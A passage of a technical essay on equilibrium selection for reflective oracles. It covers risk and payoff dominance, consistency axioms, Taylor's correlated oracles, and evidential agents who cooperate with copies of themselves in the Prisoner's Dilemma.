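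The case for payoff dominance is that both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium and know this about each other. Harsanyi and Selten assume that rational players can rely on each other to act on this, and they rank payoff dominance above risk dominance. Van Damme is not fully convinced. The hunters need to trust each other, and he cites Robert Aumann's argument that talking beforehand cannot create trust where none exists. In van Damme's version of the game, a hare is worth 3 if the other hunter goes after the stag and 2 if both hunt hare. A hunter who intends to hunt hare therefore gains by persuading the other to hunt stag, so a promise to hunt stag is weak evidence that the hunter will keep it.

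The case for risk dominance rests on individual caution. Hunting stag pays only if the other hunter does so with probability at least 3/4, whereas hunting hare pays if the other hunts hare with probability at least 1/4. For games of this size, Harsanyi and Selten also derive risk dominance from four axioms:

1. In every game, either one equilibrium dominates the other or the two tie, and never more than one of these holds.
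2. If the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, the two tie.
3. The ranking depends only on the players' best replies.
4. If one player's payoff in an equilibrium rises and nothing else changes, an equilibrium that was ahead or tied is now ahead.

Most of the argument relies on the third axiom, which allows payoff changes that preserve best replies. Subtracting 3 from a hunter's payoffs whenever the other hunts stag lowers the payoffs of both actions equally, so the best replies stay the same. Each hunter then gets 1 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare, and 0 if their choices differ. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 3 also preserves the best replies, and makes the two hunters' payoffs 1 and 3 if both hunt stag and 3 and 9 if both hunt hare. If the 9 were a 1, the game would be symmetric with opposed preferences, and the equilibria would tie by the second axiom.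 Raising the 1 to 9 puts hare ahead by the fourth axiom.

This calculation also shows why payoff dominance is an awkward rule for choosing an oracle. After the subtraction, the equilibrium with the higher payoff for both players is hare instead of stag. But if all payoffs are divided by 4, the comparison machines for the two games return 1 with the same probability for any given strategy of the other hunter. The reflection conditions use only these probabilities, so they are the same for both games. A rule that favours the equilibrium with higher payoffs therefore has to use the payoffs in the players' programs.

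Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects between the two pure equilibria of Chicken. Payoff dominance fails because each driver prefers a different equilibrium. Risk dominance fails because it compares the products of the drivers' deviation losses, which are equal. In both equilibria, the driver who swerves would lose 2 by deviating and the driver who goes straight would lose 1. Harsanyi and Selten also require a symmetric game to have a symmetric solution, which leaves only the mixed equilibrium, the only inefficient one of the three.

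### Where the selected equilibrium must jump

Suppose a hunter receives a bonus b for hunting hare (a fine if b is negative), so that a hare is worth 3 + b. Hunting stag is still worth 4s if the other hunter hunts stag with probability s, so the mixed equilibrium has s = (3 + b)/4.

| Bonus b | Equilibrium probabilities of hunting stag | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −3 | 1 | stag | stag |
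| between −3 and −1 | 0, (3 + b)/4, 1 | stag | stag |
| between −1 and 1 | 0, (3 + b)/4, 1 | stag | hare |
| above 1 | 0 | hare | hare |

Payoff dominance switches from stag to hare at b = 1, where a hare becomes worth as much as a share of a stag. Risk dominance switches at b = −1, where the losses from deviating, 1 − b for stag and 3 + b for hare, are equal. Any other rule must also jump at some b from −3 to 1. Selecting the mixed equilibrium can't avoid the jump, because its probability of hunting stag rises from 0 to 1 as b increases over this range, while a continuous rule would need that probability to fall from 1 to 0.

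Tolerating small errors does not remove the jump. Suppose a rule may select any strategies from which no player can gain more than t by changing alone, and let m be the mixed probability (3 + b)/4. If both players hunt stag with a probability halfway between m and 1, each can gain (1 − m)² by always hunting stag. If the probability is halfway between 0 and m, each can gain m² by always hunting hare. As b rises, a continuous path from stag to hare must cross the upper halfway point before the lower one. If t is below 1/4, the path can cross the upper point only where m is above 1/2, and the lower point only where m is below 1/2. Since m rises with b, the lower crossing would have to come first, so no continuous path exists. Letting the two hunters use different strategies does not remove the jump either.

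A Kakutani map, which may return a whole set of strategies at the jump, cannot do it either. Its graph is closed, so the set at the jump would have to contain the strategies from both sides. Because the set is convex, it would also contain everything in between, including strategies that are not even approximate equilibria.

Pauly (2009), in *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?*, proves that finding an exact equilibrium from real-valued payoffs is discontinuous, and hence not computable, even in one-player games. If one action has payoff 0 and the other has payoff b, the player has to switch actions at b = 0. If small errors are allowed, the player can avoid this jump by shifting probability gradually between the actions near b = 0, where a wrong choice barely lowers the payoff. The hunters in the Stag Hunt cannot do this, because intermediate strategies would lower their payoffs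 substantially.

### Why one oracle cannot follow either rule everywhere

Each rational bonus gives a different program, and one oracle has to answer queries about all of them. Every reflective oracle therefore makes the agents play some Stag Hunts with almost the same payoffs very differently. This might be tolerable if the games were independent, but a program can make the bonus depend on what the hunters do.

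Suppose a gamekeeper asks the oracle whether a hunter hunts stag with probability greater than 3/4. If the answer is 1, the gamekeeper adds a bonus of 4 for hunting hare, which makes a hare worth 7. If the answer is 0, the gamekeeper imposes a fine of 4 for hunting hare, which makes a hare worth −1. Suppose also that both hunters submit the same query, so each hunts stag with the same probability s.

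- If s is above 3/4, the gamekeeper must get the reply 1. A hare is then worth 7, more than any stag, so s = 0.
- If s is below 3/4, the gamekeeper must get the reply 0. A hare is then worth −1, less than even a failed stag hunt, so s = 1.
- If s equals 3/4, hunting stag is worth 3. The hunters randomise only if a hare is also worth 3 on average, so the gamekeeper must get each reply half the time.

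Only the third case is consistent. A hare is then worth 3 on average, so the hunters face the original Stag Hunt. Payoff dominance selects hunting stag and risk dominance selects hunting hare, but every reflective oracle makes the hunters play the mixed equilibrium. So no reflective oracle can follow either criterion in every Stag Hunt that its programs play.

One could reply that this is really a three-player game. The gamekeeper can be a best-response agent that earns 3/4 for imposing the fine. For paying the bonus, it earns 1 if the hunter goes after stag and nothing otherwise. This game has a single equilibrium, so there is nothing to select. But then a selection rule has to treat two hunters differently depending on whether their payoffs are fixed numbers or averages that result from someone else's strategy.

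Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, show that the conflict is general. They build on Peleg and Tijs (1992), in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Form*, who characterise Nash equilibrium by its behaviour when some players leave the game. Three requirements are involved:

- **One-person rationality:** in a game with one player, the solution consists of the strategies that maximise that player's payoff.
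- **Consistency:** if some players are committed to their part of a solution, the other players' part is a solution of the smaller game that remains.
- **Non-emptiness:** every game has a solution.

A rule that satisfies non-emptiness, one-person rationality and consistency has to return every Nash equilibrium, so it cannot select among them. In the gamekeeper example, non-emptiness requires the three-player game to have a solution, and one-person rationality and consistency ensure that the solution is a Nash equilibrium. The game has only one Nash equilibrium, so that must be the solution. If the gamekeeper is then committed to tossing a fair coin, consistency requires the mixed equilibrium to be a solution of the ordinary Stag Hunt.

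A rule for choosing an oracle has to violate consistency. It must satisfy non-emptiness because an oracle must answer every query, and reflection already makes a lone agent maximise its payoff. The rule could relax one-person rationality by breaking a lone agent's ties in a particular way, but this would not help with the hunters.

Hillas and Kohlberg describe a weaker requirement that such a rule might keep, the small worlds axiom. If the payoffs of a group of players do not depend on anyone outside it, the group should play the same way whether or not the game includes the outsiders. This matches how oracles work, since what programs do depends only on the replies to a closed set of queries. The hunters in the gamekeeper example are not a small world, because the gamekeeper affects their payoffs.

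### Axioms for a fixed set of players

Brandl and Brandt, in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, reach a similar result without removing any players. They call two actions of a player clones if both give every player the same payoff whatever the others do, and they consider rules that return at least one set of strategies for every game. The rule that returns all Nash equilibria is the only one that satisfies three axioms:

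- **Consequentialism:** a player can shift probability freely between clones, and deleting a clone changes neither the probabilities of that player's other actions nor the other players' strategies.
- **Consistency:** if players would use the same strategies in two games with the same actions, they also use them when a coin toss, fair or biased, determines which game they are in and they have to choose before the toss.
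- **Rationality:** if one action is strictly better than all of a player's other actions whatever the others do, the player takes it with positive probability.

Taken together, the reflective oracles produce every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, so they satisfy these axioms. A rule that discards some equilibria but always keeps at least one still satisfies rationality, so it must violate consequentialism or consistency.

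Trembling-hand perfection violates consistency. In Brandl and Brandt's example, player 2 has three actions and always gets nothing. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

| Game and player 1's action | Against player 2's first action | Against the second | Against the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, first action | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Game A, second action | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Game B, first action | 4 | 0 | 2 |
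| Game B, second action | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss, first action | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss, second action | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The equilibrium in which player 1 takes the second action and player 2 takes the third is trembling-hand perfect in game A and in game B. In game A it survives if player 2's mistakes usually lead to the first action, and in game B if they usually lead to the second. But when a fair coin determines which game is played, player 1's second action is weakly dominated, so the equilibrium is no longer trembling-hand perfect. This can easily happen to an agent, because the world programs of Fallenstein and colleagues can draw the game at random.

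Payoff dominance and risk dominance violate consistency too. Consider two stag hunt games in which both hunters get 3 if they both choose hare and nothing if their choices differ. In the first game, hunting stag together gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 1. In the second, these payoffs are swapped. Payoff dominance does not rule out hare in either game, because one hunter always prefers it. Risk dominance selects hare in both, because the product of the hunters' payoffs is 9 for hare and 8 for stag. But if a fair coin determines the game, hunting stag together gives each hunter an expected payoff of 4.5. Stag then payoff-dominates hare and also risk-dominates it, since the products are now 20.25 for stag and 9 for hare.

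Harsanyi and Selten's full theory also violates consequentialism. They derive the solution from perturbed games in which every action has the same small probability of being a mistake, so cloning an action makes that kind of mistake more likely. Van Damme gives an example where this changes what the other player should do. A single reflective oracle also violates consequentialism, because its replies fix one division of probability between clones and the axiom requires a rule to allow every division.

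Consistency is less compelling as a requirement for selecting an equilibrium than for deciding which equilibria are possible. Before the coin toss, both hunters gain by switching from hare to stag, although in each separate game one of them would lose by switching. They therefore have a good reason to play the combined game differently from the separate games.

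## What changes if the oracle's answers can be correlated?

If an oracle's answers can depend on each other, agents can coordinate in ways that independent randomising rules out. Any mixture of acceptable oracles is also acceptable. But allowing correlation adds even more oracles to choose from, and best-response agents still defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Private advice from a mediator

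Robert Aumann proposed correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the advice while the others follow theirs. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows that this is the same as requiring each advised action to be a best response given whatever the advice reveals about the others' actions.

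In Chicken, a driver who swerves always gets 2, and a driver who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves and 0 otherwise. The mediator can toss a fair coin to decide which driver swerves. The driver told to swerve knows that the other will go straight, so she gets 2 by obeying and would get 0 by disobeying. The other driver gets 3 by obeying and would get 2 by swerving. Before the toss, each driver expects 2.5, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden compare this arrangement to a traffic light in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*. Independent drivers cannot expect 2.5 each, because that would require exactly one of them to swerve every time. They can guarantee this only if neither randomises, and then one gets 3 and the other gets 2.

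More generally, let a be the probability that both drivers swerve, b that only player 1 does, c that only player 2 does, and d that neither does. Player 1's advice must pass two tests:

- After "swerve", obeying is at least as good if 2(a + b) ≥ 3a, which means a ≤ 2b.
- After "straight", obeying is at least as good if 3c ≥ 2(c + d), which means c ≥ 2d.

Player 2's tests are a ≤ 2c and b ≥ 2d. The mixed Nash equilibrium, with a = 4/9, b = c = 2/9 and d = 1/9, satisfies all four tests with equality. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

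With these payoffs, correlation only lets the drivers randomize over the three Nash equilibria, which they could do with a public coin. Private advice can do better in Aumann's version of Chicken, where two drivers who both swerve get 6 each, a driver who swerves alone gets 2 while the other gets 7, and both get 0 if they crash. The mediator chooses each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so the driver expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. Each driver expects 5 overall, whereas no lottery over Nash equilibria gives both drivers more than 14/3. The advice has to be private because a driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would go straight.

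*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reports that most people in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to tell why.

### An oracle as mediator

Jessica Taylor, one of the three people who introduced reflective oracles, later built an oracle that acts as a mediator. Her construction uses a finite set of machines that provably halt. An oracle assigns each machine one answer, and a correlated oracle is a probability distribution over such oracles. A single draw from this distribution determines every machine's answer, so the answers can be correlated.

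Each machine asks a question of the form "which of these options has the highest expected value?" The machine lists the options and gives each a value, which can depend on which oracle has been drawn. For example, to ask whether machine N gets the answer 1 with probability above p, a machine can list two options. Option 1 is worth 1 if N's answer is 1 and 0 otherwise, and option 0 is always worth p.

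Taylor calls D reflective if every answer that can occur is correct after conditioning on that answer. Suppose machine M gets answer a with positive probability. Conditioning on this answer means discarding all oracles in which M gets a different answer and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Option a must then have the highest expected value, or tie for it.

In a game, each player i gets a machine Mᵢ whose options are the player's actions. The value of an action is player i's payoff for taking it while every other player j takes the action O(Mⱼ). Player i then takes the action O(Mᵢ). Reflection requires that, given O(Mᵢ), no other action has a higher expected payoff, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. So the reflective distributions for these machines are the correlated equilibria of the game, just as the ordinary reflective oracles of Fallenstein and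 colleagues correspond to Nash equilibria.

### Why a question cannot depend on its own answer

Taylor lets a machine's question depend on the answers to other machines, but not on the answer to that machine itself. Without this restriction, the liar paradox returns. Suppose M offers options 0 and 1, and each option is worth 1 if M's answer is the other option and 0 otherwise. Whichever answer the oracle gives, the other option is better, so neither answer is correct.

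An ordinary reflective oracle avoids the paradox by randomising its answer to create a tie, but conditioning on that answer removes the uncertainty that made the tie possible.

The restriction also means that the two drivers in Chicken can't share one machine, as they could with an ordinary oracle. If they did, both would get the same answer in every draw, so a driver told to go straight would know that the other was going straight too. With separate machines, the oracle can give them different advice.

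### Existence and convexity

Taylor's first theorem is that a reflective distribution always exists. The proof starts with distributions that choose each machine's answer independently. Each such distribution determines a set of best options for each machine. The proof maps the distribution to all the independent distributions that put probability only on those options. As with ordinary reflective oracles, Kakutani's theorem gives this map a fixed point, which is a distribution where every answer with positive probability is a best option.

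These answers are still correct after conditioning. Because they are independent, learning M's answer does not change the probabilities of the others. M's question does not depend on its own answer, so M's best options stay the same. If the machines are players in a game, this fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, so the proof does not need any correlation.

Correlation is needed for the second theorem, which states that the reflective distributions form a convex set. Take two of them, D₀ and D₁, and let a biased coin decide which one to draw the oracle from. Suppose machine M gets answer a:

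- If only one of the two distributions can give this answer, the oracle must have come from that one, where a is correct.
- If both can give it, the conditional distribution is a weighted average of the two conditional distributions. Option a is at least as good as every other option under both, so it is also at least as good on average.

Suppose the programs A and B each ask whether the other's answer is more likely to be 1 or 0. An ordinary oracle must answer 1 to each with the same probability, either 0, 1/2 or 1. A correlated oracle can also use the probabilities in between, by answering 1 to both with any probability w and 0 to both otherwise. If A's answer is 1, B's is certainly 1 too, so the answer is correct even if w is small.

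### An earlier attempt

Taylor and others had already tried to define a correlated oracle at a May 2015 workshop at Stanford. They also used a distribution over whole oracles, but checked each answer against the overall distribution, without conditioning on that answer. They called the resulting concept a joint Nash equilibrium and found that it differed from correlated equilibrium.

In a joint Nash equilibrium, every action that a player might take must be a best response to the overall distribution of the other players' actions. The agents ignore what their own answer reveals about the others, though with three or more players they do take account of correlation among the others. With two players, each player's overall probabilities must therefore form an ordinary Nash equilibrium, while the two actions can still be correlated. In Chicken, the two concepts disagree in both directions:

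| How the drivers' actions are drawn | Expected payoff for each | Joint Nash equilibrium? | Correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each swerves independently with probability 2/3 | 2 | yes | yes |
| A fair coin decides which one swerves | 2.5 | no | yes |
| Both swerve with probability 2/3, otherwise they crash | 4/3 | yes | no |

The fair coin fails the joint Nash test because each driver swerves half the time overall. Going straight against such a driver has an expected payoff of only 1.5, so "straight" looks like bad advice to an agent that ignores what the advice implies about the other driver. In the last row, each driver swerves with overall probability 2/3, so both actions seem equally good, although a driver who hears "straight" could infer that a crash is coming. Joint Nash equilibria do not form a convex set either, since the fair coin is a mixture of two of them but is not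 one itself. The workshop participants suspected that other hypothetical comparisons would produce correlated equilibria, but they ran out of time before finding one.

### Removing the jump in the Stag Hunt

As a bonus b for hunting hare rises from −3 to 1, any rule that selects a Nash equilibrium must jump at some point. A correlated oracle can avoid this jump. For every b in this range, both "stag for both" and "hare for both" are equilibria, so any lottery between them is a correlated equilibrium. The oracle's answers can therefore result in both hunters hunting stag with probability (1 − b)/4 and both hunting hare otherwise, and this probability falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as b rises.

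Taylor's follow-up, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, proves a general result of this kind. If the values of the options depend continuously on some numerical parameters, the set of reflective distributions is a Kakutani map of those parameters. The two theorems already show that each set is non-empty and convex, so it remains to show that the map has a closed graph. Suppose the parameters converge, and a sequence of distributions that are reflective for them converges too. Any answer that is possible in the limit is also possible from some stage onwards, and from then on no other option has a higher expected value. Because the expected values are continuous, this still holds in the limit, so the limiting distribution is reflective for the limiting parameters.

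A Kakutani map does not always contain a continuous rule. For example, a lone agent choosing between payoffs of 0 and b still has to switch actions at b = 0. But the result may help agents reason about how their own policies affect the equilibrium, because fixed-point theorems apply to Kakutani maps.

### More oracles to choose from

Correlation makes the selection problem larger. In the Stag Hunt, an ordinary reflective oracle can give each hunter an expected payoff of only 3 or 4. A correlated oracle can give both hunters any payoff from 3 to 4, and it can still lead both to hunt hares every time. In Chicken, a correlated oracle can use a coin with any bias to determine who swerves. Every bias is efficient, but the two drivers prefer different ones.

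Correlation also doesn't remove the need for a shared oracle. Aumann proves that players play a correlated equilibrium if it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected utility given their information, but he assumes that they share a prior. Without that assumption, almost any outcome is possible. In his zero-sum example, both players expect to win 3. The hunters with different oracles had the same problem.

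Some correlated equilibria can be discarded by letting the mediator make mistakes. Huang, Kline and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, use this idea to define a refinement that gives zero probability to weakly dominated actions. In the small ultimatum game, it would prevent the responder from rejecting the unequal offer. In the Stag Hunt, neither action is weakly dominated, so it excludes neither on these grounds. The refinement also loses some of the advantage of correlation, because the remaining equilibria form a finite union of convex sets, which need not be convex.

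### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a correlated oracle answers "cooperate" with positive probability. Given that answer, defecting would raise the player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, so the answer is wrong and the oracle is not reflective.

The same argument excludes every strictly dominated action in any game, even when the answers are perfectly correlated. The agent treats its answer as evidence about the other player, but doesn't treat the alternative action it is considering as evidence. Cooperating with an exact copy does not self-ratify for the same reason. In an evidential equilibrium, by contrast, the agent treats the alternative action as evidence too.

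Aumann discusses why a player's own choice should be part of the information used to predict others. He says the player conditions on the information that led to the choice, rather than on the choice itself. On this view, a player who considers disobeying has the same information as before and should make the same prediction.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker concept in which players decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear its advice. Players can then end up taking dominated actions. Forges and Ray describe a game with three actions for each player whose only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. If both players commit in advance to following a particular device, each has an expected payoff of 4, even though player 1 takes a strictly dominated action a third of the time. But *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) notes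 that the two concepts coincide when every player has only two actions, so coarse correlated equilibrium does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma either.

### How hard is it to find a correlated oracle?

Taylor conjectured that an algorithm can find an approximately reflective distribution for a finite set of questions in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Taylor suggested reducing the problem to finding approximate correlated equilibria. No proof seems to have been published. In the suggested reduction, each machine is a player, its options are actions and their values are payoffs. Because no question depends on its own answer, the reflective distributions are exactly the correlated equilibria of this game.

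Known algorithms can then handle much of the computation by simulating players who repeatedly adjust their actions according to how much they regret not having played differently. For n players with at most m actions each and payoffs from 0 to 1, Hart and Nisan give an upper bound of 32nm ln(2nm)/ε² payoff look-ups on average, where ε is the most a player can gain by ignoring the advice. For 100 machines with two options each and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3.8 million look-ups, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers. The number of these look-ups needed to approximate a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

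Whether this settles the conjecture depends on two details. The values must be quick to calculate, but Taylor requires only that the machines halt, which could take a very long time. The error ε is also an average over the advice a player might receive, so a rare answer could still be badly wrong. If every answer has to be nearly optimal conditional on receiving it, the regret algorithms alone do not prove the conjecture. An exact correlated equilibrium would meet this stricter requirement. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's approach, with later improvements, finds one in polynomial time for many kinds of games, provided there is a fast way to calculate expected payoffs when the players randomise independently.

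Finding a good correlated oracle can be much harder than finding just any correlated oracle. For a game small enough to write out as a full payoff table, linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding one is NP-hard for many larger games with short descriptions, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, prove that in such games it can be NP-hard even to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one has.

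## Would agents that treat their own choice as evidence cooperate?

Agents that treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's choice can cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but only if they have suitable beliefs about how the two choices are linked. A reflective oracle does not supply those beliefs, and agents without them defect.

### Conditioning on the action

A causal agent calculates the expected utility of W_A(a), which puts the action a into the world program at the point of decision. An agent that follows evidential decision theory leaves the world program W alone and calculates

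E[u(W) | A = a],

the average utility over those runs of the actual world in which it takes action a. It then takes the action with the highest average, which is the action it would be happiest to learn that it had taken.

The two calculations can give different answers only if the action is correlated with something it does not cause. With a known reflective oracle, the actions of two players who move at the same time are not correlated. Suppose two exact copies submit the same query, the oracle replies 1 (cooperate) with probability x, and both agents know x. Replies to separate calls are independent, so player 2 cooperates with probability x whether player 1 cooperates or defects. With payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0, cooperating is worth 2x − 1 and defecting is worth 2x. A causal agent calculates the same values, so both kinds of agent should defect.

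This reasoning works only if x is strictly between 0 and 1. If x = 1, the agent never defects, so the conditional expectation for defecting is 0 divided by 0. Someone then has to specify what the agent believes about defecting, and that belief can support cooperation.

The two choices are also correlated if the agent does not know x. Suppose it thinks x is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If it cooperates, the probability that x is 0.9 rises to 0.9, so the copy cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the copy cooperates with probability 0.18. Cooperating is then worth 0.64 and defecting 0.36. The agent could be uncertain about the oracle, the other player's program or its own program, as long as both choices depend on the answer.

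But an agent that finds cooperating better will cooperate every time, so x was neither 0.9 nor 0.1. A theory of evidential cooperation has to explain how the agent's beliefs can stay accurate when it acts on them.

### An equilibrium for evidential players

Taylor and others also proposed an equilibrium for evidential players at the May 2015 workshop in Stanford where they tried to define a correlated oracle. It starts from a probability distribution over combinations of the players' actions, which may be correlated. Each player values an action by their expected payoff conditional on taking it. The distribution is an ε-evidential equilibrium if, up to a small error ε, each player maximises this conditional payoff. An evidential equilibrium is defined as a limit of such distributions as ε goes to zero, to avoid conditioning on events of probability zero.

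Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, because the players' actions are independent and conditioning on one player's action doesn't change the probabilities of the others'. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also an evidential equilibrium. If mutual cooperation has probability 1 − ε and mutual defection has probability ε, a player who cooperates is certain that the other does too and gets 1, while a player who defects is certain that the other defects and gets 0. As ε goes to 0, the distribution tends to certain mutual cooperation.

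A reader objected that the definition reduces to a much simpler test. One can put almost all the probability on the desired outcome and use the tiny remainder to make every alternative look bad. In a game with two players and two actions each, this works for every outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves. In Chicken, for example, a driver can guarantee a payoff of 2 by swerving, so only the crash fails the test. Both drivers swerving passes, although each would gain by going straight alone. If the remaining probability is on the crash, a driver who considers going straight expects the other to do the same.

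Taylor agreed that the definition was probably wrong and proposed another. Every combination of actions must have positive probability, and each player must maximise their conditional payoff exactly. The evidential equilibria are these distributions and their limits. Since each player sometimes takes each action, all of a player's actions must be equally good. The following probabilities meet this condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

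| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Player 1 defects | 0.08 | 0.12 |

If player 1 cooperates, player 2 does so with probability 0.72/0.80 = 0.9, which gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0.8. If player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates with probability 0.08/0.20 = 0.4, and the expected payoff is again 0.8. The probability of mutual cooperation can approach 1 while the players remain indifferent, so mutual cooperation is still an evidential equilibrium.

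Taylor then added that this version seemed wrong too. One fault is that a game in which a single player chooses between $1 and $2 has no equilibrium, because the two actions are never equally good and so no distribution meets the condition.

Her last suggestion was to imitate trembling-hand perfection, with players who maximise their conditional payoff in games where they sometimes make mistakes. The lone player would then take the $1 only by mistake. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depends on how the mistakes are correlated. If two cooperators make mistakes independently, a player who defects almost certainly meets a cooperator and gets nearly 2, so cooperating is not the best action. If they usually make mistakes together, a defector usually meets another defector, so cooperating is still the best action. The definition would therefore have to specify how mistakes are correlated,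 and that choice would determine whether the players can cooperate.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* derives the link between the players from the agents' beliefs. The paper defines a universe as a probability distribution over whole histories, including the agent's actions and everything it perceives. The agent has a prior over universes and predicts with their weighted average, ρ. One part of ρ, the self-model, predicts the agent's next action, and the other predicts what the agent will perceive after each action it might take.

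The agent updates its beliefs about universes after its own actions as well as after its perceptions. If it cooperates, it gives less weight to universes in which it was unlikely to cooperate. If the other players also tend to behave differently in those universes, its predictions about them change too.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extended causal and evidential decision theory to agents that alternate between acting and observing. They found one natural extension of the causal theory and two of the evidential theory. The Google team use the evidential extension that conditions on individual actions instead of on a whole policy. A causal agent with the same prior would update only on what it perceives.

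To make the conditional expectations well defined, the team require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every finite history a positive probability. The agent can therefore calculate what defecting would indicate even if it always cooperates. A prior has a grain of uncertainty if, for example, it includes a universe in which everything happens at random.

Conditioning on actions makes no difference if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent. The team prove that the agent then behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that updates only on its perceptions. They measure the departure from independence in a universe by

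log [w(universe) / (w(policy) × w(environment))],

where w is the prior probability. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to a pair of unconditional cooperators and 1/2 to a pair of unconditional defectors. Each policy and each environment has probability 1/2, so the measure is log₂ 2, or one bit, for both universes. The team call this functional similarity and give two reasons to expect it: agents may have a common origin, as copies of one AI model do, or they may have found similar solutions to similar problems.

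### When two copies cooperate

The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent that do not know they are copies. They play repeatedly and see each other's past actions, but each cares only about the current round, so every round is strategically a one-shot game. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other player running the same policy as itself, and probability 1 − α to the other player being a stranger whose policy is drawn independently from the same list of deterministic policies.

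Suppose both have defected for k rounds, and let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy from the list does this against a defector. A copy was certain to match the agent's actions, whereas a stranger would have done so with probability mₖ. The probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

c = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

If the agent now cooperates, a copy will too, and if it defects, a copy will defect. A stranger's expected behaviour is the same either way. Cooperating therefore adds c to the probability that the other player cooperates. This raises the agent's expected payoff by 2c, while the act of cooperating lowers it by 1, so the agent cooperates if c is above 1/2, or equivalently if α is above mₖ/(1 + mₖ). With Lewis's stakes of $1,000 against $1,000,000, c would only need to be above 0.001.

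As long as the agents defect, c never falls, because their actions always match. The probability mₖ falls towards a limit m, the prior probability that a policy defects forever against a defector. If α is above m/(1 + m), the agents eventually start to cooperate and never stop. Otherwise, they defect forever.

For example, let mₖ = 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ. The limit is 0.1, so α must be above 1/11, or about 0.09.

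| Prior probability α of facing a copy | What both agents do |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | cooperate from the first round |
| 0.25 | defect for two rounds, then always cooperate |
| 0.05 | always defect |

In all three rows, the two agents are exact copies and their predictions become accurate. They defect in the last row because they began with too little confidence that they were copies. In this example, therefore, some priors guarantee cooperation and others make it impossible. The example assumes that both agents have the same prior and break ties in the same way.

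The team favour a high α because a universe with two identical agents is simpler. It takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it more weight. But this compares only one universe of each kind, while α depends on the total weight of each kind, and there are far more ways to combine two different agents than to duplicate one.

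They also prove a more general result about the Solomonoff prior, which weights each program by 2 to the power of minus the length of its shortest description. Under this prior, an agent's policy and its environment are always dependent, whichever programming language the descriptions are written in. But dependence alone does not produce cooperation. In the example, any α above 0 makes the two players' policies dependent, yet an α of 0.05 leads to permanent defection.

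### Embedded equilibria

The team define two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Beliefs about actions the agent never takes come from a limit, as in the 2015 definition. Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is a subjective embedded equilibrium, supported by the same beliefs as the workshop's, which assign probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. Each agent believes that it cooperates if and only if the other does, and nothing contradicts this belief because neither ever defects.

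In an embedded equilibrium, the agents instead agree on how to evaluate a deviation. They share a distribution q over the universes that nature or a designer allows. The actual probabilities determine what an agent's action indicates about the others, unless the agent never takes that action, in which case q determines it. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if q gives probability only to universes in which both players act alike. If q keeps the other player's behaviour fixed, as in a Nash or correlated equilibrium, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

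In a single round, agents can cooperate in an embedded equilibrium only if they do so with certainty. An agent that cooperates with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 sometimes takes each action, so the actual probabilities apply to both. The other player's choice in that round is independent of the agent's, so the agent's expected payoff is higher by 1 if it defects.

Two theorems connect learning with these equilibria in infinitely repeated games where the players know their own payoffs and see all past actions. They require a "grain of truth", which holds if each agent's prior gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. Under these conditions, the agents' play and beliefs come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If all the agents also share the same ρ, their play comes arbitrarily close to that of an embedded equilibrium. The theorems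 do not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and permanent defection is among the possibilities.

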